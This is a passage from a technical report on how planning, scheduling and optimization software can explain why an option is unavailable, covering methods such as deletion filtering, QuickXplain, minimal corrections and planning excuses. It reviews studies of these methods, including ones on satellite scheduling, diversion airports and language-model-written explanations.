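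- The option is available if, on at least one path, every condition holds.
- The option is unavailable if, on every path, at least one condition fails.

An explanation of why something happened can follow the one path that led to it, but an explanation of why something did not happen has to account for every path that might have led to it. Often one condition blocks every path. If the Norwegian airport is shut, all 50 itineraries fail for the same reason, and "the airport is shut" is a complete answer. Explaining is harder when different conditions block different paths. For example, the curfew rules out Dunmore at low speed and the fuel reserve rules it out at high speed, so neither rule alone explains the exclusion.

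It is also hard to check why an option is missing. A captain who doubts that the jet can reach Ashby can look at the proposed route, but if the software leaves out Dunmore as unreachable, there is no route to look at, and the captain has to trust that the software considered every possibility. It may not have, as when the emergency landing planner reached its computing limit.

Krarup and colleagues answer a question about a missing action by making the planner produce a plan that includes it, then showing that plan beside the original. This works when the option was outranked, but not when it is infeasible, because then no such plan exists.

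Another problem with absences is that there are too many of them. Dunmore is unavailable partly because the jet has no extra fuel tank, and partly because nobody persuaded the town to abolish the curfew ten years ago. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, ask why only some of the indefinitely many absences belong in an explanation, and answer by amending the Difference Condition. Comparing Dunmore with Corran rules out the missing tank as a difference between them, because Corran is on the list even though the jet has no extra tank. The comparison does not rule out every useless cause, however. The town near Corran has no curfew, so the failure to abolish Dunmore's is a difference, but a crew in the air can do nothing about it. An operator needs to know the differences that somebody can still act on.

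### The contents of a full answer

Putting the questions and the theory together gives eight things that a full answer should contain.

| What the answer should give | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The expectation it is answering | The crew asks about Dunmore and gets a description of Corran |
| Whether the option is impossible, forbidden or outranked | The crew gives up an airport that only came fourth, or tries to negotiate with a fuel limit |
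| All the conditions that jointly block it | The crew removes one obstacle and runs into another |
| The data behind those conditions, and their age | The crew accepts a block that rests on an old weather report |
| How long the block will last | The crew turns away from an airport that reopens in ten minutes |
| Who can lift it | The crew asks the control tower for something that only the airport's manager can grant |
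| What would lift it | The crew asks for an extra hour when five minutes would do |
| The nearest option still open | The crew knows why Dunmore is out but still has to find somewhere to land |

The evidence for these eight items is uneven. The studies of plans and programs support stating what the person expected, since people often left this unsaid and were sometimes mistaken. The need to list all the blocking conditions follows from the logic of absences. The robot questions give some support for including the data and the duration, and slightly less for saying who has authority. Nobody in these studies asked specifically for the nearest open option, but it is on the list because an operator has to do something next and a refusal alone does not help with that. The studies did not test whether people make better decisions when given all eight.

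Here is how the list works out in one case. It is 21:14, and the captain taps Dunmore to find out why it is missing. A poor answer would be:

> Dunmore unavailable: night curfew.

This is true, and it is much better than a blank screen. It is also dangerous. The captain knows that the curfew starts at 22:00 and can see that flying faster would get the jet there in time. But flying faster would use part of the fuel reserve, which the message does not mention. A full answer would be:

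> Dunmore is within range, but tonight you cannot meet both its curfew and your fuel reserve. At economical speed you would land at 22:04, four minutes after the curfew starts. At full speed you would land at 21:58 with 150 kg less fuel than the required reserve. No speed in between meets both limits. The fuel reading is live, and the wind forecast dates from 18:00. The curfew ends at 06:00. Dunmore's duty manager can delay its start, and a five-minute delay would be enough. Corran is on the way, stays open all night and meets every rule.

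The captain can now ask for five minutes while flying towards Corran, and the crew loses nothing if the request fails. The captain can also see that the block comes from rules, not physics, which would matter if someone on board fell seriously ill. Because the forecast is three hours old, the crew might check the wind before calling anyone.

The aid won't always have everything on the list. For example, it may have no record of who can extend a curfew at a small airport. It should then show that this information is missing, because a crew that sees no name may conclude that nobody can extend the curfew.

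### Long answers and busy people

The full answer has 95 words and takes about 24 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, which is a long time in a cockpit. Reading time is one objection to a full answer. Miller's review supports others, finding that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and that complete explanations put too great a burden on them. It also cites research in which people found explanations with fewer causes more believable and more valuable.

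That last finding is also a reason to be careful with short answers. A captain might find "night curfew" more convincing than the full account because it leaves out the fuel. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better when the goal is to build trust. It would be worse for an operator, who will act on the answer and be responsible for the result.

A better solution is to start with a short answer that opens into a longer one:

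> Dunmore: 4 minutes after curfew, or below fuel reserve if you fly faster. Corran is open.

This answer takes about four seconds to read. It leaves out the age of the forecast, the duty manager and the length of the extension, which the captain can get with another tap. It keeps both blocking conditions, because dropping either would suggest a remedy that does not work. If there were six conditions, the short answer could give the number and name the hardest to change, so that nobody fixes an easy one and assumes the option is now available.

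The Whyline similarly answered "why did" questions with at most two of the conditions that had led to an event, plus the events that had set their values. Programmers could then double-click an event to see what had caused it. Ko and Myers kept the first answer small because they thought more detail would make the important parts harder to see. Programmers found the tool useful for 16 of their 19 "why didn't" questions. In six debugging situations that came up both with and without the tool, those who had it found the error almost eight times as fast on average. But this comparison, with nine programmers in total, tested the whole Whyline against no Whyline, so it does not show how much the layering contributed.

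Layering also has a drawback, because some people will never open the second layer. The short answer should include anything that could change what the operator does next, such as the age of a wind forecast that is so old the exclusion might be wrong.

Sometimes even four seconds is too long, as it probably would have been at Warsaw. But a production planner with an hour to rearrange a schedule can read the whole answer and follow up each part. If the aid has stored the answer with the data it used, the captain can do the same after landing and then show the airline why the flight went to Corran.

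## Computing the reason from the constraints

A diversion aid has to compute that the curfew and the fuel reserve together rule out Dunmore before it can show the captain that reason. Many schedulers can compute such reasons with the solver they already contain, and so can configurators, which help a customer choose compatible options for a product such as a car. A solver is a general-purpose program that takes a list of constraints and a scoring rule, and searches for the best-scoring solution that meets every constraint. To answer a why-not question, the software adds a constraint requiring the missing option and runs the solver again.

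### Forcing the option in

*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) presents such a system for satellites that photograph the Earth to order. When an operator asks why the schedule leaves out a customer's order, the system adds the constraint that the schedule must include it. The solver then searches for a schedule that meets this constraint and all the others.

If no feasible schedule includes the order, the order is infeasible, and the system extracts a minimal infeasible subset, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were removed. If a feasible schedule does include the order, the order was only outranked. The system then compares that schedule with the original and reports which other orders drop out and how much lower the score is.

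*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025), which lets people question an optimization model in plain language, includes an example of an outranked option. A user asks why the plan does not build a steam boiler or a furnace. The answer is that requiring at least one of them raises the plan's cost from $0.673 million to $1.329 million.

Khan's system lists the orders that a requested order would displace, then removes any that could share a schedule with the requested one. Suppose a satellite has room for any two of images A, B and C. The schedule contains B and C, and adding A pushes out C. Since A and C could fit together, the check as Khan describes it would remove C from the list, and the operator would be told incorrectly that A displaces nothing.

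Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, use a single search to tell whether an option is infeasible or outranked. They force the option in and require the new solution to score at least as well as the original. If nothing clashes, the option is as good as the one the system recommended. If the score requirement is part of the clash, they treat the option as outranked, and otherwise as infeasible. The software never has to find the best solution that includes the option, which saves time on hard problems. On benchmark problems in project scheduling, the solver took a median of 31.2 seconds to find the best schedule and 3.3 seconds to find a clash. However, the user does not learn how much worse the option is.

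### Finding the constraints that clash

A scheduling problem may have hundreds of constraints, most of them unrelated to the missing option. The simplest way to isolate the relevant ones is to remove one constraint at a time and check whether a solution appears. If the problem still has no solution, that constraint was not necessary for the conflict and stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. John Chinneck and E. W. Dravnieks published this method, called deletion filtering, for linear problems in 1991.

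Here it is for Dunmore, with the requirement to land there held fixed throughout.

| Rule removed | Can the jet now land at Dunmore? | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The runway is long enough | No | Stays out |
| The jet lands before the curfew | Yes, at 22:04 | Goes back in |
| The crosswind is within limits | No | Stays out |
| The jet keeps its fuel reserve | Yes, at 21:58 | Goes back in |
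| A parking stand is free | No | Stays out |

The curfew and the fuel reserve are left. Five rules took five checks, and 1,000 rules would take 1,000. Each check is usually easier than the original problem, because the solver can stop at any solution instead of looking for the best one. On small problems the extra computation hardly matters. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), which uses deletion filtering to help language models correct their own logic programs, describes it as negligible compared with a single call to the language model.

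QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, saves checks by discarding constraints in bulk. It splits the list in half and tests the first half alone. If that half already clashes with the forced option, the whole second half can go after one check. Otherwise, QuickXplain holds the first half in place while it searches the second half for constraints that the clash needs. It then keeps only those and searches the first half in the same way. Each search splits its own list again until single constraints remain. For n constraints and a clash of size k, this takes at most about

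2k × log₂(n/k) + 2k

checks. If two constraints out of 1,000 clash, that is about 40 checks instead of 1,000. The advantage disappears when most of the constraints belong to the clash, but an operator could do little with such a long explanation anyway. Vidal, Felfernig and colleagues, in *Explanations for over-constrained problems using QuickXPlain with speculative executions*, describe a parallel version, which starts some checks before it is clear that the search will need them.

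QuickXplain also lets the designer rank the constraints. If there are several clashes, it favours one made up of high-ranking constraints. For an operator, it is safer to rank constraints that nobody can change, such as range, above those that somebody can, such as a curfew. Otherwise, if Dunmore is both out of range and under curfew, the answer may mention only the curfew.

### An image that no satellite can deliver

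Khan tested deletion filtering on a simulated schedule with three radar satellites, ten image orders and one ground station, on Svalbard in the Arctic. A satellite has to store each image until it passes a ground station and can send the image down (a downlink). Two of the satellites never come within reach of Svalbard. The third comes within reach four times in the 12-hour simulation, but it has only 1.6 GB of free storage, and each image needs 1.8 GB.

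Three of the orders could have gone to either type of satellite. For each, the system reported both the missing downlink on two satellites and the lack of storage on the third. The answer needs both reasons because, as with the Norwegian itineraries, each blocks only some of the ways to take the image.

The two reasons also suggest different remedies. An extra ground contact is hard to get because the operator has to arrange it with whoever runs the station. Freeing 0.2 GB on the third satellite might be much easier, but an operator told only about the downlink would have no reason to try it.

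Khan compared these explanations with those of a method that inspects the finished schedule without using the solver. It checks each possible way to take an image, picks the one with the fewest obstacles, and reports those obstacles. In all three joint cases, it reported the missing downlink but not the lack of storage. It also cited the missing downlink for two other orders that the lack of storage was enough to block. An operator who acted on that could have paid for a ground contact that made no difference.

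The schedule included one of the ten orders. Of the rest, two were outranked and seven were infeasible. The explanations for those seven cited 15 constraints, an average of 2.1 per order and never more than three. All 15 passed Khan's soundness checks, which test whether the constraints cited for an order conflict and whether each is necessary to the conflict. When Khan altered the problem to remove the kinds of obstacle cited, all seven orders became feasible. Eight runs with different random seeds gave identical explanations.

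These results are weaker evidence than the perfect scores suggest. Deletion filtering guarantees soundness, so the score of 15 out of 15 mainly shows that Khan implemented it correctly. Khan also graded the comparison method against the solver's explanations, and a method that reports on only one way to take each image was bound to miss joint causes. Khan concedes that checking every candidate would make the method cite fewer irrelevant reasons, but argues that it still could not prove two kinds of constraint jointly necessary. Khan used only one test instance, designed to produce joint causes, so the study does not show how often they arise in practice. No operators took part, so it also does not show whether the explanations would improve their decisions.

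The method was fast enough for planning work. Finding the schedule took 6 milliseconds, and explaining all seven infeasible orders took 440 milliseconds. In larger simulated problems with ten satellites, the time per explanation rose from 0.18 seconds with 25 orders to 11.3 seconds with 200. Explaining every infeasible order in the largest problem took about 14 minutes, but an operator who asked about one order would wait only for that explanation.

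### When there are several clashes

A minimal infeasible subset is enough to prove that an option is impossible, but it may not include everything that has to change. Suppose the crosswind at Dunmore is also over the limit. The crosswind alone then rules out Dunmore, and so do the curfew and the fuel reserve together.

If deletion filtering tests the rules in table order, it now reports only the crosswind. When it removes the curfew, the crosswind still prevents the landing, so it leaves the curfew out. If it tests the crosswind rule first, it reports the curfew and the fuel reserve instead. Both answers are sound and minimal, but a captain who dealt with everything in either one would still find Dunmore unavailable.

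A minimal correction, by contrast, has to break every clash. At Dunmore, the wind must drop and the crew must get either a later curfew or permission to use part of the reserve. *Representative Explanations for Over-Constrained Problems* (O'Sullivan, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2007) gives a slightly larger example. A customer wants a convertible with a roof rack, a CD player and leather seats, and has a budget of 3,000 for these options. The leather costs 2,600 and the other options cost 500 each. Convertibles cannot have roof racks. There are four clashes and five minimal corrections. Each cell of the table shows which concession breaks the clash at the top of the column.

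| What the customer gives up | Roof rack, convertible | Budget, roof rack, leather | Budget, convertible, leather | Budget, CD player, leather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and roof rack | Roof rack | Both | Budget | Budget |
| Budget and convertible | Convertible | Budget | Both | Budget |
| Roof rack and leather | Roof rack | Both | Leather | Leather |
| Convertible and leather | Convertible | Leather | Both | Leather |
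| Roof rack, convertible and CD player | Both | Roof rack | Convertible | CD player |

No single concession is enough. A customer who saw only the clash between the budget, the roof rack and the leather might give up the roof rack and then discover that a convertible with leather seats is over budget too.

Khan's claims about completeness overlook this. Khan counts an explanation as complete if the constraints it cites are enough to prove that the order is infeasible. One minimal infeasible subset always meets that standard, but it may not include every obstacle. Khan also writes that removing any one of the cited constraints makes the order feasible, which is true only if there is no other clash. Khan says deletion filtering finds "the smallest set of rules", but it does not always do so. At Dunmore, it can return the curfew and the fuel reserve when the crosswind alone is enough to rule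 out the order.

Khan's own example may contain another inconsistency. All three satellites have the same storage capacity, and Khan gives the figure of 1.6 GB free without limiting it to one of them. If it applies to all three, a 1.8 GB image does not fit on the two satellites without a downlink either. Giving one of them a ground contact after it takes the image would then not make the order feasible, because it would also need an earlier contact to make room. But Khan states that removing either obstacle makes the order feasible. Khan does not report removing the two obstacles separately, so the test in which all seven orders became feasible does not show whether removing one is enough.

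When an option clashes with several constraints, an explanation can also present it as outranked when it is infeasible. Suppose Dunmore is out of range and would score below Ashby even if it were in range. The method used by Lera-Leri and colleagues might find the clash with the score requirement and miss the one with the fuel constraint. The captain would then read that an unreachable airport is merely second best, a more dangerous mistake than the reverse. The software could avoid this by first checking whether the option is feasible without the score requirement.

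Finding every clash would solve these problems, but there can be far too many. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) describes a program called CAMUS that computes every minimal correction before it lists any clashes. On hard problems, CAMUS often got stuck computing the corrections, while another program, MARCO, could at least produce some of the clashes. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that the number of minimal corrections can also be very large, with as many as 184,756 for a customer with 20 wishes.

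They suggest showing a representative selection instead, in which every wish the customer could keep is kept at least once and every wish that might have to go is dropped at least once. This never takes more corrections than there are wishes, and three are enough for the car. A careless selection can mislead. If every correction shown kept the CD player, the customer would not learn that leather seats are possible within the budget.

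### Working out what to change

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which deals with goals in planning, uses clashes to answer "Why is the task unsolvable?" and corrections to answer "How can I make the task solvable?" An operator who asks the second question usually also wants to know how much a constraint has to change. For example, the duty manager might delay Dunmore's curfew by five minutes tonight, but nobody will abolish it.

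Chen and colleagues compute such amounts by letting the solver exceed some of the limits at a price. If the original constraints are Ax ≤ b, where x stands for the decisions and b for the limits, the solver finds decisions x and increases δ that

minimise Σ wᵢδᵢ subject to Ax ≤ b + δ and δ ≥ 0.

Here δᵢ is the amount added to limit i, and wᵢ is the cost of each unit added. In one of their examples, a manufacturer must raise the maximum capacity of its first facility by at least 50 units. The solver has to satisfy all the constraints at once, so its answer resolves every conflict, whereas fixing a single minimal infeasible subset may leave others unresolved.

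The designer has to choose how much weight to give a change in each limit. Chen and colleagues weight all changes equally, though they note that the weights could differ. For Dunmore, equal weights would treat a one-minute change in the curfew as equivalent to a one-kilogram change in reserve fuel. The designer also has to choose which limits may change. The operator of a chemical plant that cannot reach 99% purity usually cannot improve the underlying reaction, but may be able to persuade the customer to accept a less pure product.

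Khan proposes weighting each possible change by how hard it is for satellite operators to make. Accepting more cloud in an image would have a low weight, and adding a ground contact would have a high one. The system might report that an order fits if the operator accepts 28% cloud cover instead of 20%, or adds a 12-minute contact at a particular station. It would then solve the full scheduling problem with the change to confirm that it works. Khan has not yet tested this weighted version.

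An operator may prefer a larger correction to the smallest one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models*, criticise systems that offer only the smallest fix. Their system, tested on 50 types of delivery problem, offers several routes that trade distance against how far they break the constraints. A dispatcher might accept a delivery that is ten minutes late instead of two if it saved an hour of driving. *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty Through Conflict-Directed Relaxation* weighs the loss from weakening a schedule's requirements against the risk of failing to meet them. Its method has supported decisions in deep-sea exploration and transit management.

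Some corrections make a problem feasible but make no practical sense. In *OptiRepair*, Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2026) gave 22 language models faulty supply-chain problems and the clashes a solver had found in them. On average, the models made only 27.6% of the infeasible problems feasible, and about one in four of the feasible repairs violated supply-chain theory. For example, raising a capacity limit can remove a clash by letting a site order ten times as much as it can physically handle. Small models the researchers trained for the task made 97.2% feasible, so language models can do the task. But a clash does not show which of its constraints is wrong. If the stock calculation clashes with a capacity limit, somebody may have understated the capacity, overstated the demand or entered the wrong delivery time.

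### Putting the result into words

A solver identifies constraints by codes that mean nothing to most operators. The simplest remedy is to write a sentence for each constraint in advance. *ASP-driven User-interaction with Clinguin* (2025) describes an interface that displays such sentences when a user's choices leave no valid solution. Khan labels each constraint with a category such as "storage" or "downlink". As long as the labels are right, these methods cannot introduce a false reason, but a reader given a list of eight sentences may have to work out how they fit together.

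Language models can write the connected version. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early OptiChat, which used GPT-4 to discuss clashing constraints with users. The paper cites ANALYZE, an expert system from the 1980s, as a forerunner. In the 2025 version of OptiChat, a language model interprets the question and writes the answer, while ready-made functions do most of the analysis.

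Chen and colleagues tested this version with 172 questions about 24 optimization models. With OpenAI's o3 as the language model, OptiChat correctly handled 89.7% of the questions about restoring feasibility. When o3 had to write its own code instead of using the ready-made functions, the share fell to 33.3%. With GPT-4.1, the same change lowered it from 89.7% to zero. Newer models write much better code, so the gap may well be smaller now.

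Why-not questions were harder, and o3 got 78.4% of them right. For these, the language model has to write the constraint that forces the missing option in, and a mistake there can produce a correct answer to a different question from the one the person asked. *TRACE-CS* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) describes a system for explaining university course schedules that guards against this. It shows the student its interpretation of the question and waits for confirmation before computing an explanation.

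Vasileiou and Yeoh judged all of TRACE-CS's answers to 550 questions correct, compared with 54.1% of those from GPT-4.1 alone, which had the same rules but no solver. TRACE-CS's answers averaged 82 words, against 159 for GPT-4.1, which tended to list most of the rules that applied instead of the few that clashed. TRACE-CS took 14.7 seconds per answer, and GPT-4.1 took 4.3.

A language model can leave out part of a clash even when it is given every constraint involved. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the clashing constraints from degree plans and project schedules, either as a plain list or with a graph of which constraints affect the same decisions. With the list, its explanations mentioned an average of 64% of the reasons for degree plans and 69% for project schedules. With the graph, they mentioned 84% and 85%. The remaining omissions still matter, because every constraint in a minimal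 infeasible subset is needed to show why the option is impossible. "Night curfew" is likewise an incomplete explanation without the fuel reserve. The omissions came mainly from clashes with five or more constraints, so they might be rare in a problem like Khan's, where no clash had more than three.

A language model can also add claims that are not in the solver's answer. Lera-Leri and colleagues measured how many reasons each explanation mentioned and how readable it was, and neither measure would detect an addition. In one of their examples, a student asks why an introductory programming course is not in the fourth semester. Part of the solver's answer is that a compulsory course on operating systems requires either Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming. GPT-4o's explanation names both courses and continues, "These subjects, in turn, need to be completed" before the compulsory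 one. The researchers call this explanation free of mistakes, but GPT-4o has changed "or" to "and". The recommended plan does not include Object Oriented Programming, so a student who believed the explanation might take an unnecessary course.

In another of their examples, the language model had the plan and the course data but no solver result, and it invented the whole reason. The student asked why the introductory course was not in the third semester, where it would have fitted just as well. The model replied that this would violate prerequisite timing, following the question's suggestion that something must be wrong with the third semester. The solver finds no conflict in this case, so a system that runs it first can tell the student that either semester would work.

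Khan's rule is that the wording may rephrase or reorder the solver's result but must not add to it. Designers need a way to enforce this, because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. They could reject any sentence that doesn't include the code of the constraint behind it. That would catch many invented reasons, but probably not an "or" that had become an "and". Displaying the solver's labels under the text would at least let a careful reader check the text against them.

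### Faithful to the wrong constraints

An explanation can match the solver's constraints exactly and still mislead the operator, because the constraints themselves may be wrong. If somebody entered Dunmore's curfew as 22:00 when it is 23:00, the solver will correctly prove that the jet cannot meet the 22:00 curfew, and the explanation would pass Khan's soundness checks. The captain could catch the mistake only if the explanation gave the curfew time.

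This risk grows when a language model writes the constraints from a description in words. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, describes "silent formulation failures", in which the code runs without errors but encodes the wrong problem. In one set of tests it covers, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a problem that the solver could solve in 91.1% of cases, but only 0.5% matched the description.

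Tools of this kind may also treat a real conflict as a coding error. *ORPilot* (2026) describes one that responds to an infeasible result by telling the language model to revise the constraints and try again. If the user's requirements conflict, this wastes time and eventually fails. A revision that succeeded by deleting a real limit would be worse, because the user would get a plan that cannot work. The paper recommends extracting the conflicting constraints and explaining the conflict, for example by telling the user that weekly production capacity conflicts with minimum demand in week 3. According to the paper, no known tool both wrote its own constraints and did this as of May 2026.

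A solver's explanation can't include a constraint that the solver was never given. Khan's system filters out some possibilities before the solver starts, including any chance to take an image when the forecast cloud cover is too high. Suppose a satellite has two chances to photograph a site for an order, but the filter removes the first because of cloud and a lack of storage blocks the second. The explanation will include only the lack of storage, even if accepting a little more cloud would be enough to make the order feasible. To include the cloud, the designer has to give the solver the cloud limit as a constraint or keep a record of what the filter removed.

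## Explaining why a plan or robot cannot do what was asked

An option can also be unavailable because no series of actions leads to it. A household robot may be able to clear a kitchen table but have no way to get into the kitchen. Each action in a plan changes what is possible afterwards, so the obstacle may come several steps before the action the user asked for.

### A robot and two locked doors

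A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. The state is the set of facts that are true at the moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. If s is the current state, the robot can take action a when pre(a) ⊆ s, and the new state is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) and add(a) are the facts that the action makes false and true. A plan is a sequence in which each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is true at the end.

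*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) gives a puzzle small enough to try every method on. A robot stands in a hall with one door to a kitchen and another to an office, and its goal is to be in the kitchen. The paper numbers the rooms, but this report names them.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move through a door | The robot is next to the door, and the door is unlocked | The robot is in the next room |
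| Pick up a key | The robot is in the same room as the key | The robot holds the key |
| Unlock a door | The robot is next to the door and holds its key | The door is unlocked |

The kitchen and the office are both locked, and each room's key is inside the other, so no plan can get the robot into the kitchen. In an easier version, the office is open and a spare kitchen key lies in the hall. The robot then needs three actions: pick up the spare key, unlock the kitchen and go in.

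### Trying out the user's suggestion

Suppose someone watching the easier version asks why the robot did not use the key in the office. Adding a restriction that requires this action produces a plan with five actions, so the answer is that the suggestion works but takes two more steps.

*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) proposes wrapping this method around whatever planner an organisation already has. Users get explanations from a planner and a model they trust, and the software checks each new plan against the original model. Krarup and colleagues wrote restrictions for seven kinds of question. Users can add one restriction after another, and they may conclude that their own plan is better than the planner's.

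An example from Cashmore and colleagues shows how the comparison can go wrong. Two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. A robot must scan a shelf before a pallet goes on it, and a robot cannot scan while holding a pallet. In the original plan, Tom scans shelf 6 and drives away, leaving behind a pallet that has to go to shelf 1. The user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. Forcing Tom to do so lengthens the plan from 20.003 to 23.504 units of time.

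But in the new plan, Tom picks up the pallet, immediately puts it down and drives away as before. Jerry still delivers both pallets. Loading takes 2 units and unloading takes 1.5, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. The user would learn how much time a pointless action adds, but not whether Tom could usefully have carried the pallet. Judging by the rules, a more likely reason is that nobody had scanned shelf 1 yet, and Tom could not have scanned it while carrying a pallet.

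Cashmore and colleagues recognise that this plan would not satisfy the user. They suggest searching for further plans until one depends on the requested action, or letting the user add a restriction such as not putting the pallet back. They suspect that no way of encoding the question can guarantee a plan that depends on the action.

### Changing the starting state

With both doors locked, there is no second plan to compare with the first. Göbelbecker and colleagues instead look for an "excuse", a change to the starting state that would make the task solvable. For example, the robot could reach the kitchen if it had the office key. An excuse is like a minimal correction, but it changes facts about the world instead of relaxing limits. It may add objects, such as a new key, but it may not achieve the goal directly by placing the robot in the kitchen.

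Most unsolvable tasks have many excuses, so the researchers define what makes one better than another. An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes. Moving both keys into the hall is not acceptable if moving one is enough, as it is here. A good excuse is an acceptable one that no deeper excuse explains. "The kitchen door is locked" is a poor excuse for a robot that could unlock the door if it could get to the key. Sometimes the explanations are circular, as they are here, where an unlocked office would let the robot get the office key, and the key would let it unlock the office. The researchers count all the excuses in such a circle as good. A perfect excuse is a good one with the lowest cost, based on the cost the designer assigns to each change.

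An ordinary planner can find excuses if the software gives it extra actions that work like magic, such as making the office key appear in the robot's hand. The planner may use these actions only before the robot's first real action, and each carries a penalty so large that the best plan uses as little magic as possible. The magic actions in that plan are the excuse.

To test this, Göbelbecker and colleagues deleted facts or objects from standard planning problems. A fast search found excuses for most of these problems within a few seconds, though some storage problems took several minutes. Finding the lowest-cost excuse could take far longer. In one delivery problem, the fast search found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in about a second, while an exhaustive search took 29 minutes to find one with a cost of 4.5. An operator would rarely want to wait that long for a slightly smaller change.

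The idea of excuses came from a real household robot whose vision system sometimes failed to detect objects on a table. If the system misses a cup, the planner cannot find a way to fetch it. If the robot gave the excuse "I could do this if there were a cup on the table", a person who can see the cup would know that the robot's data is wrong. Excuses also appear in Kambhampati's *Explicable Planning and Replanning for Human-in-the-loop Decision Support*, a 2016 proposal to NASA for helping operators plan human space missions.

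An excuse gives a remedy but only hints at the reason. Someone told that the robot needs the office key may look for it without realising that it is behind the locked kitchen door. The remedy may also be impossible. For example, "Dunmore would be in range if it were 30 miles closer" fits the definition of an excuse unless the designer rules out such changes.

### The first step that no plan can reach

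People tend to break a long task into subgoals. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, therefore explain failure by naming the first necessary subgoal that the system cannot reach. An unsolvable task has no plans to extract subgoals from, so they ignore some of the facts until the task becomes solvable and find what every plan for the simplified task must achieve. They then put the facts back and test those subgoals in order.

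In the puzzle, the software could ignore the lock on the office. Every plan would then have the robot enter the office, pick up the kitchen key, and return to the hall to unlock the kitchen. With the lock restored, the first subgoal the robot cannot reach is being in the office. The software would then explain, "The robot has to get the kitchen key from the office, but the office is locked and its key is in the kitchen."

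How useful the explanation is depends on what is ignored. Ignoring the kitchen lock also makes the puzzle solvable, but the robot then walks straight in. The only subgoal left is being in the kitchen, and the user already knows the robot can't get there.

In a more realistic example, a planetary rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample. A mission controller with a less detailed map asks why the rover doesn't take the rock from one place and the soil from another. The explanation is that the rover cannot cross certain stretches of ground and therefore cannot reach the rock. Both parts are useful, because the first supplies a fact missing from the controller's map and the second shows why that fact matters to the request.

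Sreedharan and colleagues asked people recruited online which explanations they preferred in a dialogue about a delivery. In one comparison, 95% of 39 people preferred an explanation based on the unreachable subgoal, with or without one example of a failed plan, to a list of three failed plans. In another, about 75% of 60 people preferred an explanation that mentioned the subgoal to one that gave only a failed plan. The second result is weak because two of the three choices mentioned the subgoal, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them 67% of the time. Neither comparison tested whether the explanations helped people understand the problem.

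The method solved all 40 test problems. Average times ranged from 8 seconds for stacking blocks to 34 minutes for rovers with too little energy. Its explanations were also short. For satellite problems, an explanation covered 6 details of the planning model on average, compared with about 44 for a description of the full model.

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as fuel or speed. Its method looks for waypoints that every plan must pass through and explains the failure by naming one the system cannot reach.

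Sarwar (2025) points out in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* that no procedure can determine for every hybrid task whether a plan exists. When a planner finds no plan, there may be none, or the planner may have missed it. To address this, Sarwar analyses which states the system can reach within set bounds. An accurate message would include those bounds, for example "no route exists with fewer than 20 actions", because a longer route might still work.

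### What the user does not know

Sometimes the person asking is mistaken about the situation. Someone who wrongly believes that the office is open, for example, may see no good reason for the robot's failure to fetch the key. Model reconciliation treats this as a difference between the system's planning model and the user's, and looks for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that would make the system's answer make sense.

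When the user has suggested specific actions, the corrections have to show that the suggestion fails. If M is the user's model and E is a set of corrections, the software looks for the smallest E such that

cost(π, M + E) = ∞ for every plan π that contains the suggested actions,

where an infinite cost means that the plan cannot work. In the puzzle, a user who thinks that the office is open and that its key is in the hall needs two corrections. A user who already knows where the key is needs only one.

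The software therefore needs information about what the user believes. It can treat the user as knowing nothing, but the explanation may then be long. Sreedharan and colleagues assume only that the user has some simplified version of the system's model. Reconciliation also doesn't help a user who knows all the facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them. Showing that user the unreachable subgoal is more useful.

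A more serious limitation for operators is that reconciliation assumes the system's model is correct. If the captain knows that Dunmore's manager has already extended the curfew, the diversion aid's model is the one that needs correcting.

*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) built reconciliation into a decision aid for a fire chief dealing with a small fire in Tempe, Arizona. The chief can respond to a suggested plan by listing other actions it should contain. In the paper's example, the chief wants to send both small and big fire engines, post on social media and speak to reporters. In the software's model, sending the small engines rules out sending the big ones, and posting on social media rules out speaking to reporters.

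One correction is enough to refute this list, so the explanation covers only the post and the reporters. A chief who gave up the post would then face the clash between the engines. Another RADAR-X function finds every clash in the list and prompts the chief to choose which action to drop from each. In this example, it took about 30 seconds, compared with 51 seconds for the single explanation.

Two other functions suggest revised plans. One keeps as many of the chief's actions as possible. Here it kept the small engines and the reporters, which may have been the two the chief cared about least. The other function lists the largest combinations that work and lets the chief choose.

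The rule about reporters is also flawed. Valmeekam and colleagues explain that reporters will pick up the news from social media, so the chief does not need to speak to them separately. That makes the conversation unnecessary, but in the model it is impossible. A chief might have good reasons to use social media and also speak to reporters, and an explanation that this cannot be done would be faithful to the model but wrong.

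In a study of the explanations, 35 students chose a delivery plan, and the software then suggested a different one that made sense only given two facts the students did not have. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 20 asked why the software had chosen its plan over all others, and 12 asked why it had not chosen theirs. Among those who learned the two facts one at a time, 83% accepted the software's plan, compared with 42% of those who learned both at once. The groups were small and the students picked their own question, so the gap may reflect which students asked which question. Valmeekam and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

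### Instructions that a robot cannot follow

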